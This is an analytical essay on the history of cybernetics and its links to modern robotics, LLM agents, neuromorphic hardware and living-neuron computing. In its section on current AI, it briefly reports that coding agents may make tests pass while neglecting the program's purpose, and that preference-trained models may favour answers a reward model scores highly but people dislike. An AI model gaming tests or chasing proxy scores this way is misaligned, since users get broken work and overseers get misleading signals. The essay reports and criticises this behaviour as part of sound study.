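The Mansfield amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, made such grants much harder to get. It barred the Defense Department from funding research in the 1970 budget year unless the work had a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. *WUC, Page 15*, a timeline of the period at Illinois, lists the amendment alongside the anti-war protests of October 1969, when nine thousand people marched in Champaign. Congress softened the wording a year later, but military sponsors kept asking for useful results.

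Von Foerster could not find enough sponsors on these terms and regarded this as a personal failure. Published dates for the laboratory's closing range from 1974 to 1976. According to one account, it closed when he retired at 65. He was born in November 1911, so if that account is right, 1976 is the most likely date.

The amendment explains why the laboratory closed when it did, but not why AI survived the same rule. AI laboratories suffered too, as growth in ARPA's budget stopped towards the end of the 1960s and Shakey eventually lost its funding. But the AI groups had started the decade with far more money, and they could describe their work in military terms. Charles Rosen, who led the Shakey project, recalled a defence official who supported it in the hope of getting a mechanical spy. Von Foerster's laboratory increasingly studied how observers describe the systems they belong to, and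 could not offer the military anything similar.

AI research kept its funding even though it had not solved the general problem of intelligence. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* described AI techniques as quite advanced on "toy" problems such as puzzles and games, but treated people's general knowledge about space, time and one another as an unsolved problem.

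### Why the machines lost

Historians disagree about which of these causes mattered most. Technical failure explains the end of the homeostat line well. Ashby had shown by 1952 that a larger homeostat would take impossibly long to adapt, and DAMS did not solve the problem. Technical failure explains less well why McCarthy and his colleagues chose a new direction at Dartmouth, since they committed to programs years before anyone had proved the limits of perceptrons.

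Digital computers explain why people stopped building special hardware. The IBM 704 on which Rosenblatt demonstrated his perceptron in 1958 cost $2 million, but one computer could run any number of experiments. Computers could simulate neurons as well as manipulate symbols. Rosenblatt simulated his perceptron on one before building the Mark I, and a programmer could also have simulated a homeostat and its environment. The computer alone therefore cannot explain why programmers mostly chose not to write such simulations.

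Olazaran emphasizes rivalry and resources. He argues that people treated *Perceptrons* as decisive because its side had won the controversy, and that its technical superiority resulted from the victory rather than causing it. His argument is convincing about the book's reputation, because none of its theorems ruled out deeper networks, but it goes too far if it extends to the theorems themselves. The parity result would hold whoever had received ARPA's money, and the two sides could dispute only how much it mattered.

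In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) also describe a long conflict in which the symbolic side mocked and ostracised neural networks. They analysed 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence and found that the hundred most cited authors fall into two clusters. This is good evidence that there were two separate communities, but not of what separated them. Their search terms for the neural side include perceptrons and deep learning but not cybernetics, so their citation counts are little evidence of what happened to feedback machines.

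Margaret Boden gives a more intellectual explanation in *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016). She says that, broadly, researchers interested in life stayed with cybernetics, while those interested in mind turned to symbolic computing. A thermostat is a reasonable starting point for explaining body temperature, but it offers little help in explaining how someone understands a sentence or plans a journey. This explains why psychologists found programs attractive even when they were still weak.

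The last explanation is that cybernetics was never a coherent subject. In a notebook entry on the field, Shalizi calls it a science that "seems to have dissolved into the others". In his view, animals, machines and societies all need feedback and channels for information, but their mechanisms differ too much for a single science of control. Good work that might once have counted as cybernetics became neuroscience or control engineering. Jean-Pierre Dupuy similarly argues in *The Mechanization of the Mind* that cognitive science descended from cybernetics, which cognitive scientists then disowned. In 2021 Shalizi thought he had been a little harsh, because he no longer believed that every field that needed the ideas about feedback had absorbed them.

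Cybernetics probably disappeared after its setback mainly because it was so diffuse. It had spread across many departments without controlling any of them, and when a small laboratory in Illinois lost its grants, no larger institution was ready to continue its programme. Perceptron research had a defined problem and a learning rule, so later researchers could resume it where Rosenblatt had stopped.

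### A different kind of science?

In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), the historian of science Andrew Pickering argues that the British cyberneticians practised a different kind of science, rather than merely an early and unsuccessful form of AI. Most modern science, he says, aims to represent the world, and symbolic AI treated the brain as an organ for representing it. Ashby, Walter, Beer and Pask treated the brain as an organ of action that copes with a world too complex to know completely. Their machines performed in front of people and could surprise their builders. Pickering also thinks the field remained marginal partly because these men worked outside the usual institutions, often in their spare time, and had no regular way to train successors.

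This reading has support from Ashby, who wrote in 1948 that to a biologist "the brain is not a thinking machine, it is an acting machine". Neither the homeostat nor the tortoise contained a map, and Beer hoped to use a pond without understanding its ecology.

The rest of the British record fits less well. Something like representation is central to control in both Craik's small-scale models and Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. Ashby's methods were also quite conventional. He usually defined his terms and proved theorems before he built anything, though not with DAMS, which he could not understand.

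Pickering's contrast fits particular machines better than it fits a national school or a whole science. It is also too sharp, because an animal may use a representation to act, as a cat does if it runs to where the mouse will be. Pickering is right that symbolic AI left some of the cyberneticians' problems largely untouched. A program that proves theorems does not have to keep its balance or recover from a collision, and the tortoises had shown how much of such behaviour a simple circuit could produce in a real room.

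## Feedback through the world in robots and software agents, 1984–2026

In the 1980s some researchers returned to problems that symbolic AI had set aside, such as how a machine gets round furniture or recovers from a collision. Like Grey Walter, they expected a simple controller in a complicated room to produce behaviour that nobody had programmed in detail.

### Vehicles and layers

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary carts in *Vehicles* (1984). One of the simplest has two light sensors in front, two motors behind, and a wire from each sensor to a motor. Suppose that a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 0.6 and the right one 0.4, and that each motor turns at the speed its sensor indicates:

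| Wiring | Left motor | Right motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor drives the motor on its own side | 0.6 | 0.4 | Turns right, away from the lamp |
| The wires cross | 0.4 | 0.6 | Turns left, towards the lamp, and speeds up |

Braitenberg called the first vehicle's behaviour fear and the second's aggression. Kohler, in *A Braitenberg vehicle simulator with pseudo-physics*, reads the book as arguing that intelligence is something an observer attributes to a machine. Braitenberg also proposed a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a note on another simulator, this means that building a mechanism that behaves in a certain way is much easier than working out the mechanism by watching the behaviour. The vehicles were thought experiments, so they did not test how well such wiring copes with noisy sensors and slipping wheels.

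Rodney Brooks of MIT had to cope with both. Most mobile robots of the time worked through a chain of steps: sense, build a map, make a plan, carry it out. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the controller by behaviour instead. His first assumption was that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, an idea he credited to Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI. He planned eight levels and built the first two, with a start on the third:

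- Level 0 avoids contact. It treats every object that the sonar detects as a repulsive force, moves the robot away if the total force is large, and stops it if something is directly ahead.
- Level 1 wanders. It chooses a new heading about every ten seconds and adjusts it for the same forces.
- Level 2 explores. It picks a distant place that looks reachable and heads for it.

Each level consists of small modules that send messages along wires. A higher level can *inhibit* a module's output, blocking its messages for a set time, or *suppress* an input, replacing the usual messages with its own. For example, level 0 normally sends commands to turn away from obstacles. When level 1 has a heading, its command replaces level 0's at the input of the turning module. If level 1 stops sending, the block expires and level 0's commands get through again, so the robot still avoids obstacles if a higher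 level fails.

Brooks's robot spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room. With level 0 alone, it moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. With level 2, it detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached its goal. Level 2 used sonar because the camera vision it needed was unfinished. A sonar error sometimes placed the goal behind a wall. The robot then stopped where the pull of the goal balanced the push of the wall, and stayed there until a module that detected idleness started a search for a new goal.

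The approach did not scale well. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, credits it with dramatic early success in moving without collisions, but thinks it reached its limit with Herbert, a robot that collected drinks cans from offices. There is no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a fault. Higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning everything above it. The lack of memory also caused problems. If a sonar pulse glances off a smooth wall, the wall disappears from the readings, and a robot that keeps no record of it may drive into it.

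Gat had helped to develop a rival design, but the criticism is sound and also applies to the tortoises. Robots built in the 1990s often had three layers: fast feedback loops, a sequencer that kept a record of what had happened, and a planner that predicted what would happen next. Engineers had kept the feedback loops but once again added something like Craik's internal models on top of them.

### Swapping a robot's eyes

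Swapping the wires of a Braitenberg vehicle turns a light-seeker into a light-avoider, and the vehicle cannot correct the change. An ultrastable machine, which changes its own connections until it is stable, should be able to recover.

Ezequiel Di Paolo tested this in 2000 with a simulated robot. Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, describes the design:

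1. Each artificial nerve cell has a range of acceptable activity. When its activity leaves that range, its connections start to change.
2. Simulated evolution selected robots that approached one light after another while keeping their cells within range.
3. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, a change that the robots had not met during evolution.

The robots lost their ability to seek light and later regained it. *Need is All You Need* (2022) attributes the recovery to the changing connections.

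This is close to Ashby's own test of reversing one of the homeostat's connections. Di Paolo's robot also had to move through a simulated world, so its connections affected what it sensed next. But each cell's rule responded only to that cell's activity. Recovery therefore depended on the cells leaving their range when the robot failed to reach lights and staying in range when it succeeded. Selecting for both reaching lights and keeping cells in range makes this link likely but does not guarantee it, because a network could settle with every cell in range while the robot still failed to reach the lights.

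*Need is All You Need* objects that designers set the "homeostatic" values in such experiments arbitrarily. A robot that missed every light suffered no damage, and only the designer's selection rule removed poor performers. The objection also applies to the homeostat, because Ashby chose its 45-degree limit. It is a good reason to deny that the robot needed light, but it does not undermine the finding that changing connections can repair behaviour.

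*Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a different criticism, arguing that if someone swapped the sensors back, the network should in theory return to its original state, so the robot would have learned nothing lasting. This is a prediction rather than a measured result, and the network might settle on different connections the second time. But the design has nowhere separate to store the first adaptation while it makes the second, which was also the homeostat's main weakness as a model of learning.

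### A homeostat on wheels

Ashby speculated about a mobile homeostat that would look for bright places. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (2015) described a robot built to test the idea. A small program simulated two homeostat units, each driving one wheel. The units had no direct connection, so one could influence the other only by moving the robot and thereby changing what its sensors received.

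Four photocells supplied two signals, *L* and *R*, that depended on the direction of a lamp but not on its distance, plus a measure of overall brightness. If the brightness fell below a minimum, or a motor stuck at its limit, the program chose new connection strengths at random. It checked every three seconds and counted a setting as stable if it lasted a minute. Two fixed routines made the robot back away if it hit the lamp and return to a set distance if it strayed too far. Both ended with a new random setting.

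Many of the stable settings merely made the robot spin on the spot. This met the requirement, since a robot that stays where it is keeps the same amount of light. In a more interesting case, the robot circled the lamp in reverse, taking about 6.7 seconds for each orbit. With the strengths it had found, the motors balance when

left motor = (0.10*L* − 0.72*R*) / 0.7,

right motor = (0.34*L* + 0.10*R*) / 0.7.

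When the lamp is on the right, with *L* at −0.47 and *R* at 0.91, the left motor runs at about −1.0, which is full speed backwards, and the right motor at about −0.1. The robot reverses in a circle with the lamp on its right. The lamp stays on that side, so the signals keep the left motor running faster than the right. The orbit depends on both the connections and the lamp, and neither unit contains a description of a circle.

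Battle's robot shows that Ashby's principle can work on a real floor with real sensors, but it is weaker evidence that the principle is useful. The robot had to stay near light rather than find it, and a fixed routine brought it back when it strayed. The random search covered only four connection strengths, and Battle does not report how many settings failed or how often the robot found an orbit. A robot with many more connections would face the search problem that stopped the larger homeostat.

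Baldini (2026) argues in *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots* that robots remain largely confined to factories and other controlled places because they cannot deal with unexpected situations. Baldini studies how robots might change their own behaviour while running. In related experiments, light-seeking robots that adapted this way lost performance only gradually as more of their light sensors failed.

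### Which parts of current AI are closed loops

Today's best-known AI systems are built on large language models, neural networks that produce text. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a fixed collection of text. Each error changes the network's weights, so the training procedure is a form of negative feedback. But a bad prediction does not change the text that comes next, so in pretraining the network never encounters a situation created by its own mistake.

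Later stages and uses differ in what the model's output affects:

| Arrangement | Does the output change what comes next? | What is altered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on fixed text | No | The weights |
| Training on human preferences | Partly: the model's own answers are scored | The weights |
| Reinforcement learning in a game or a programming task | Yes | The weights |
| A finished agent using tools | Yes | Files, notes and the text in front of the model, but usually not the weights |

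Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe training on human preferences as a control loop. People judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to earn higher scores from the second. If the second model stays fixed during this last step, the loop can correct only the errors that the second model detects. Answers that it scores highly will become more common even if people would dislike them.

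An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the model's commands. For example, the model may output a command to run a test. The program runs the test and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then selects its next action. This closed loop runs through a computer, as a tortoise's loop ran through a room. Unlike a homeostat, an agent usually keeps a record of what has happened and does not change its connections.

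*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents working through thousands of steps and cites their progress in software engineering, operating computers, mathematical proof and scientific discovery. The feedback loop does not always work. An agent may read that a test has failed and still repeat its earlier plan, or it may make each new test pass but neglect what the program was meant to do.

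### Calls for a return to cybernetics

Some researchers think that these agents need the theory that Wiener and Ashby began. Wang and colleagues call their proposal "Agent Cybernetics". They argue that engineers have assembled agents by trial and error, and they derive design rules from six older ideas:

| Cybernetic idea | Example of a rule for agents |
|---|---|
| Feedback | After a failed test, reject any new edit that comes without a diagnosis |
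| Requisite variety | Supply enough tools for the situations the agent will meet |
| Homeostasis | Restate the original task every 20 to 50 steps |
| The black box | Try harmless commands before ones that change anything |
| Second-order cybernetics | Check the agent's recent actions for repetition |
| Channel capacity | Replace long records with short summaries |

The rules are specific enough to test, but Wang and colleagues report no experiments. They predict that a monitor that detects when an agent keeps repeating itself would give the most benefit for the least effort. Their claim that current agents lack such monitoring is too sweeping, since OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, already had a check for repeated actions.

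A successful trial would show that the rule works, but not, by itself, that anyone needs cybernetics to think of it. Programmers already tested commands harmlessly and asked for approval before deleting files. Wang and colleagues reply that cybernetics explains why such habits work and exposes the gaps between them. Their reply would be more convincing if engineers could use the theory to calculate a number they could not get otherwise, such as how long an agent can run before it loses track of its task. Their version of requisite variety requires an agent to have at least as much variety as its environment, but they give no practical way to measure the variety of an operating system or the web.

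Wang and colleagues also change Ashby's idea of ultrastability. In their version, when an agent keeps failing, a slow outer loop revises the acceptable limits, and so may revise the goal. The homeostat kept its limits and changed its connections. If it could have moved its 45-degree limit, it might have "succeeded" with its magnets still stuck at the side. They partly guard against this by requiring evidence for a new goal and sometimes human confirmation, but those safeguards do not come from ultrastability.

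In the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, including Yi Ma (2026), suggest calling the present period a "Renaissance of Cybernetics" rather than of AI. Their historical reason is that recent systems mostly recognise, predict and generate, as animals do, whereas the Dartmouth proposal aimed at language, abstraction and reasoning. This contrast is doubtful, because recent systems also use language and produce mathematical proofs.

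Buchanan and colleagues' technical argument is stronger. A pretrained model, however large, cannot find and correct its own errors about a changing world unless something feeds those errors back. They say that improvement still depends mainly on people testing and selecting models, which they call "artificial selection". They propose systems that keep learning by checking themselves. One part compresses an observation into an internal code, another reconstructs the observation from the code, and the system uses mismatches between the two observations to improve both parts. This loop runs inside the machine, so it does not replace a loop in which the machine acts and senses the result.

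Buchanan and colleagues have built working models, so they do more than rename existing practice. Their ToST language models use a cheaper way of relating the words in a long text, which they derived from a theory of compression. The following table gives the average prediction error on four collections of text, where lower is better:

| Model | Adjustable weights | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 124 million | 4.26 |
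| ToST-Base | 110 million | 4.84 |
| ToST-Medium | 304 million | 4.32 |
| ToST-Large | 655 million | 4.02 |

ToST needed more than five times as many weights to beat GPT-2 Base, a small model from 2019. More importantly, these models learned from fixed text, so the results test the theory of compression but not the argument for closed loops.

The clearest recent use of Ashby's work is a memory system in Li's *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2026), which borrows the homeostat's idea of two loops running at different speeds. The fast loop matches a noisy input to a stored memory, and the slow loop creates a new memory only when the mismatch is large and persistent. Li sets a high threshold for creating a memory and a lower one for returning to ordinary matching. With a single threshold of 0.5, readings that fluctuated between 0.45 and 0.55 would keep creating memories for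 the same thing.

Li's system also freezes established memories so that new ones do not overwrite them. In tests on synthetic data, it found a suitable number of memories without having it set in advance, and it kept the old ones. It recalled individual items only about as accurately as strong existing methods. This is a limited success for a cybernetic idea, and it has yet to be repeated on the messier data that an agent or robot would encounter.

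### The case for scale

The main argument against a cybernetic revival is that feedback had been available since the 1940s, but capable agents appeared only after engineers trained very large networks on huge amounts of data. Nosrati and colleagues cite GPT-3 in 2020 as evidence that a larger model could handle many language tasks with little training for each. In *Berkeley and Heiserman as an Unexhausted Architecture for Embodied Machine Intelligence*, Tucker (2026) defends the older tradition but concedes that the scale, data and hardware are often what is new, since earlier builders had already worked on machines that sense, act and adapt.

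Pretraining is a good explanation for why agents improved when they did. The loop in a coding agent is simple, but an error message helps only a model that can interpret it. Much of that ability comes from pretraining on existing human text, which is the open-loop part. Ashby's homeostat began with random settings and had to discover everything by failing, whereas an agent begins with a great deal of knowledge, so its first attempt is often close and the error helps it find what to fix. Pretraining therefore reduces the search that made a large homeostat impractical.

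The loop still matters, because a program of many thousands of lines is unlikely to be right at the first attempt, and without test results the model cannot reliably identify which part is wrong. Researchers could measure the contributions of the loop and the model separately by running one model with and without the results of its actions, and then running weaker and stronger models in the same loop. Neither comparison would require special hardware, because an ordinary digital computer can run both the model and the loop.

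## Brain-like chips, living neurons and copied nervous systems, 1989–2026

Some builders still want hardware that works more like nervous tissue than an ordinary computer does. Since the late 1980s engineers have made chips whose circuits behave like nerve cells, though the chips usually don't copy any animal's wiring. Biologists have grown living neurons on electrodes, but these cultures lack the layout of a brain. Since 2024 researchers have simulated an almost complete fly brain using a map of its wiring. These simulations come closest to copying a brain's structure, but their neurons are very simple and most of the simulations run on ordinary computers.

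### Chips with spiking neurons

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, coined the term "neuromorphic" for brain-like chips. In the late 1980s he ran transistors below the voltage at which they normally switch on. A transistor in this range still passes a tiny current, which rises exponentially with voltage, much like the current through some channels in a nerve cell. A few transistors could therefore imitate a process that a digital computer needs many steps to calculate.

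The usual circuit is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron:

1. Each incoming pulse, or spike, adds charge to a capacitor.
2. The charge leaks away all the time.
3. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the circuit sends out a spike of its own and resets the capacitor.

Suppose each spike adds 4 units of charge to a neuron that loses a fifth of its charge every millisecond and fires when the charge reaches 9. Three spikes a millisecond apart bring the charge to 4, 7.2 and 9.76, so the neuron fires. Spikes four milliseconds apart never bring it above 6.8, however many arrive. McCulloch and Pitts's logical neuron counted only the inputs of a single time step, whereas this one briefly keeps some charge from earlier spikes and needs no common clock.

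Stanford's Neurogrid, according to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), used Mead's kind of analogue circuit for the neurons and digital circuits to carry the spikes. Intel's Loihi 2 chips do the same arithmetic digitally. Intel's largest system, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 of these chips. The following figures for two other systems come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and those for the brain from *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

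| | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (IBM, 2014) | 1 million | 256 million | 0.065 W |
| Darwin Monkey (China) | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 W |
| Human brain | About 100 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | About 25 W |

Darwin Monkey uses about a microwatt per neuron, roughly 4,000 times as much as the brain. Each of its neurons has only about 50 synapses, compared with a thousand or more in the brain. Neuromorphic chips also leave out much of how a real neuron works, including the computation in its branches and the chemicals that change how it responds.

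These chips save energy because a silent neuron uses almost none. If 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, a processor that updates every connection does a million operations per step. A spiking chip handles only 20,000 connections if 2 per cent of the neurons fire, but if half of them fire it handles 500,000 and the advantage mostly disappears.

The most convincing uses are small sensors that run on very little power. Nexithon Technologies' *Innatera Put a 200-Neuron Brain in a Robot Finger* (2026) describes a chip in a robot's fingertip that told paper, plastic, foam and wood apart with 98 per cent accuracy. It reportedly used one twenty-fifth of the power of a conventional AI chip, but the figures come from the manufacturer. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) reports a spiking design that classified emotions from brain waves in 18 microseconds,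 using a fortieth of the energy of standard models.

Larger claims depend on which machines are compared. A Peking University chip modelled brain structures up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100 processor, according to Chik's *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (2026). That figure is the best case, and the A100 dates from 2020. The tests in *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) are more informative because they include the energy used to move data on and off the chip. The researchers ran the same spiking network on a SpiNNaker2 chip, ordinary processors and a graphics processor. The ordinary processors used 2.1 to 2.6 joules, and the graphics processor used 15 to 18. SpiNNaker2 was clearly faster and more energy-efficient at the simulation itself, but it used ten to a hundred times as much energy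 as the other machines to move data, which reduced its advantage.

A chip can classify a surface or a brain wave without a loop through an environment, because its answer need not affect its next input. A fingertip chip could be part of such a loop if it tightened the robot's grip when an object slipped, but the 98 per cent figure does not measure its ability to do that.

### Neurons that played Pong

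Beer and Pask had tried to use living and chemical systems as controllers without running the comparisons that would show whether their methods worked. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, ran many such comparisons with DishBrain, a culture of brain cells connected to a simulated game of Pong. They took the cells from mouse embryos or grew them from human stem cells, and spread them over a grid of electrodes. The game worked as follows:

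1. Eight electrodes stimulated a "sensory" area. The choice of electrode and the rate of its pulses, from 4 to 40 a second, indicated where the ball was.
2. Software measured the activity in two "motor" regions. Activity in one moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down.
3. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same predictable burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second.
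4. After a miss, the culture received unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses a second for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

The experimenters gave the cells no food or chemical reward. They relied instead on the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. The theory holds that a living system acts to keep its sensory input predictable, so a culture should come to avoid misses.

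Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the following fifteen:

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons that received no signal about the ball | 42 | No |
| Electrodes in a dish without cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise in a computer | 38 | No |

The average improvement was about 6 standard errors for the mouse neurons and 10 for the human ones. If the tests paired the two parts of each session, those figures equal about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. The sessions came from only 9 mouse and 11 human cultures, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of independent sessions. The human neurons also started out worse than the cell-free dishes, so part of their gain was recovery from that low start.

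By the end, both kinds of culture had longer average rallies than every control group, but they still played poorly. In the last fifteen minutes, the human neurons had more rallies of over three hits than random noise did, but not significantly more than the cell-free dishes or the neurons without a signal.

A second experiment changed the feedback. In the "silent" condition, a miss led to a pause without stimulation before the ball restarted. In the "no feedback" condition, the ball bounced back after a miss, so the cells still received its position but the paddle's movements no longer affected what they received. Only cultures with the full feedback improved over time. In the later part of the session they performed best, followed by the silent group and then the no-feedback group.

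This is good evidence that the cultures needed feedback but weaker evidence for the free energy principle. Stimulation after a miss was less predictable than after a hit, and it also lasted forty times as long. An experimenter could separate the two effects by delivering equally long but regular stimulation after misses. Ashby's homeostat suggests a simpler explanation. If misses disturb the network and hits mostly leave it alone, activity that leads to hits will tend to last, whether or not the cells predict anything. The cultures also resembled the homeostat in showing no significant improvement from one day to the next over three days of testing.

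### The word "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that a homeostat might meet. Most people use the word to mean the ability to feel. In a 2023 letter to *Neuron*, which had published the experiment, a group of neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı objected to the use of the word.

The objection is sound, because a count of hits and misses is not evidence of feeling. Others have taken the possibility of feeling seriously. *Playing Brains* considers the ethics of "silicon sentience", and *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* considers whether an organoid could have any experience. The website of Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, now links to a letter on agreeing on terms.

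### Neurons for sale

Cortical Labs sells a successor called the CL1, which TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* describes as the company's first commercial system. Customers can also run programs on the neurons remotely through *Cortical Cloud*. The company says on its home page that its neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong", but leaves out the feedback rule that the experimenters designed.

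In August 2026 a rack of 20 CL1 units started work at the National University of Singapore. Each unit has about 200,000 human neurons, which live for about six months. Cortical Labs advertises low energy use, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) points out that there is no published benchmark. A fair benchmark would have to count the energy used by the equipment that keeps the cells alive.

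In the most detailed of the newer experiments, Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute had cultures steer a simulated agent towards the source of something like a smell (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, *Embodied Neurocomputation*, 2026). The difficulty was deciding how to turn the agent's position into stimulation and the cells' activity into movement. The team tried about 1,300 combinations of settings over 4,000 hours and found 12 that consistently produced learning. With these, the cultures outperformed a standard learning program given the same amount of practice.

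Because the 12 settings were selected from 1,300, some may have passed the test by luck. If all 1,300 were useless and each had a 1 per cent chance of passing, about 13 would pass. Zhou and colleagues required learning over several episodes, which lowers that chance, but the best check would be to run the chosen settings on new cultures. The comparison also favours the neurons, because a program can train much faster than real time. The researchers' search for a suitable interface was the longest search in the experiment.

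In October 2026 Cortical Labs presented a system that links 15 CL1 units. Thompson (2026), in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, reports that the linked units did better at learning tasks than single ones. Part of such a gain could come from averaging out errors, as in von Neumann's majority vote. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, reports that the company's neurons have also controlled a robot dog. A robot dog normally has its own software for balance and stepping, so a good test would measure how much the neurons add.

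Some of this work does not use a loop. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) describes organoids, which are millimetre-wide pieces of lab-grown brain tissue. Like the robot fingertip, they classified an input, and when researchers combined them they identified Braille characters with up to 83 per cent accuracy.

### Copying a fly's wiring

A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system, which researchers trace from electron-microscope images. Before one existed for the whole adult fly brain, modellers worked with about 14 to 15 per cent of its neurons and partly guessed the connections, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

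Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the finished map into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Let *v* be a neuron's voltage above its resting level and *g* its input, both in millivolts, and let *t* be in milliseconds. Then

20 × d*v*/d*t* = *g* − *v* and 5 × d*g*/d*t* = −*g*.

The neuron fires when *v* exceeds 7. A spike arriving through *n* synapses adds 0.275*n* to *g*, and *v* peaks about 9 milliseconds later at 16 per cent of that amount. One spike can therefore fire a resting neuron only if the two cells share at least about 160 synapses. Otherwise, several spikes must arrive close together.

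To test the model, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of cell, both in the simulation and in live flies, and looked for the movement that extends the fly's proboscis to feed. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that produced the movement in live flies, and wrongly predicted it for one other type. This is better evidence than its overall accuracy of 95 per cent, because a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87 per cent. When the team randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, sugar activated the feeding neuron in only one simulation out of 100, compared with every simulation before the shuffle.

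The model had no body, so its outputs could not change its inputs by acting on an environment. Some of its errors came from missing chemistry. Others occurred because its neurons were silent at rest, which left inhibitory neurons with no activity to suppress.

Engineers have since run the fly brain's wiring on neuromorphic chips, as *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes.

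### Giving the copy a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported. The company's more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that the brain was Shiu's model and the body an existing simulation. The two exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. The brain's output went through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that descend from a fly's brain, and the team set by hand how strongly these affected speed and turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The company described the visual system as "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

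Two weeks later a group that included the biologist Bing Wen Brunton published a parody with a serious purpose. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, to a simulated fly's body. They trained a separate network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked realistically. If a trained component sits between copied wiring and a body, realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that the wiring is responsible.

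A model from the University of California, Santa Cruz, avoided training. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a newer map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The parts of the model had different origins:

| Part of the model | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Copied from images of one female fly |
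| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Predicted from the images |
| The effect of one synapse | A single number that Shiu's team had fitted to the response to sugar |
| Thresholds and timing | Taken from earlier work, the same for every neuron |
| Electrical connections between cells, and chemicals that alter their responses | Left out |
| The stepping pattern | Supplied by the body model |
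| Turning towards a smell | A rule written by hand |

The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When Minnick and colleagues rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18 per cent. They then removed the feedback loop between the fly's senses and its movements by recording its leg commands and replaying them with the senses disconnected, starting with the fly turned 30 degrees from its original heading. The replayed fly reached 2 per cent of an arena's sources, while a fly with working senses reached 94 per cent from the same start. The fly therefore needed the loop, but a robot tortoise heading for a lamp would fail the same test, so the result doesn't show that the fly's wiring computed the route.

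Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system to find out what did. In both versions the network supplied the hand-written rule with one number, the "valence", which indicated how attractive the smell was. The table gives the average number of sources reached out of 32:

| | Intact wiring | Shuffled wiring | Smell-learning centre disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network sets the valence | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
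| The experimenter fixes the valence at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

Without the rule, the fly with intact wiring found only 1.9 sources on average, no more than a fly that wandered at random. Although the rebuilt fly did not match the original's score, its results show that the wiring determined whether the fly found the smell attractive, while the rule steered it. Minnick and colleagues had found much the same when they fixed the valence themselves, and acknowledged that they had not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

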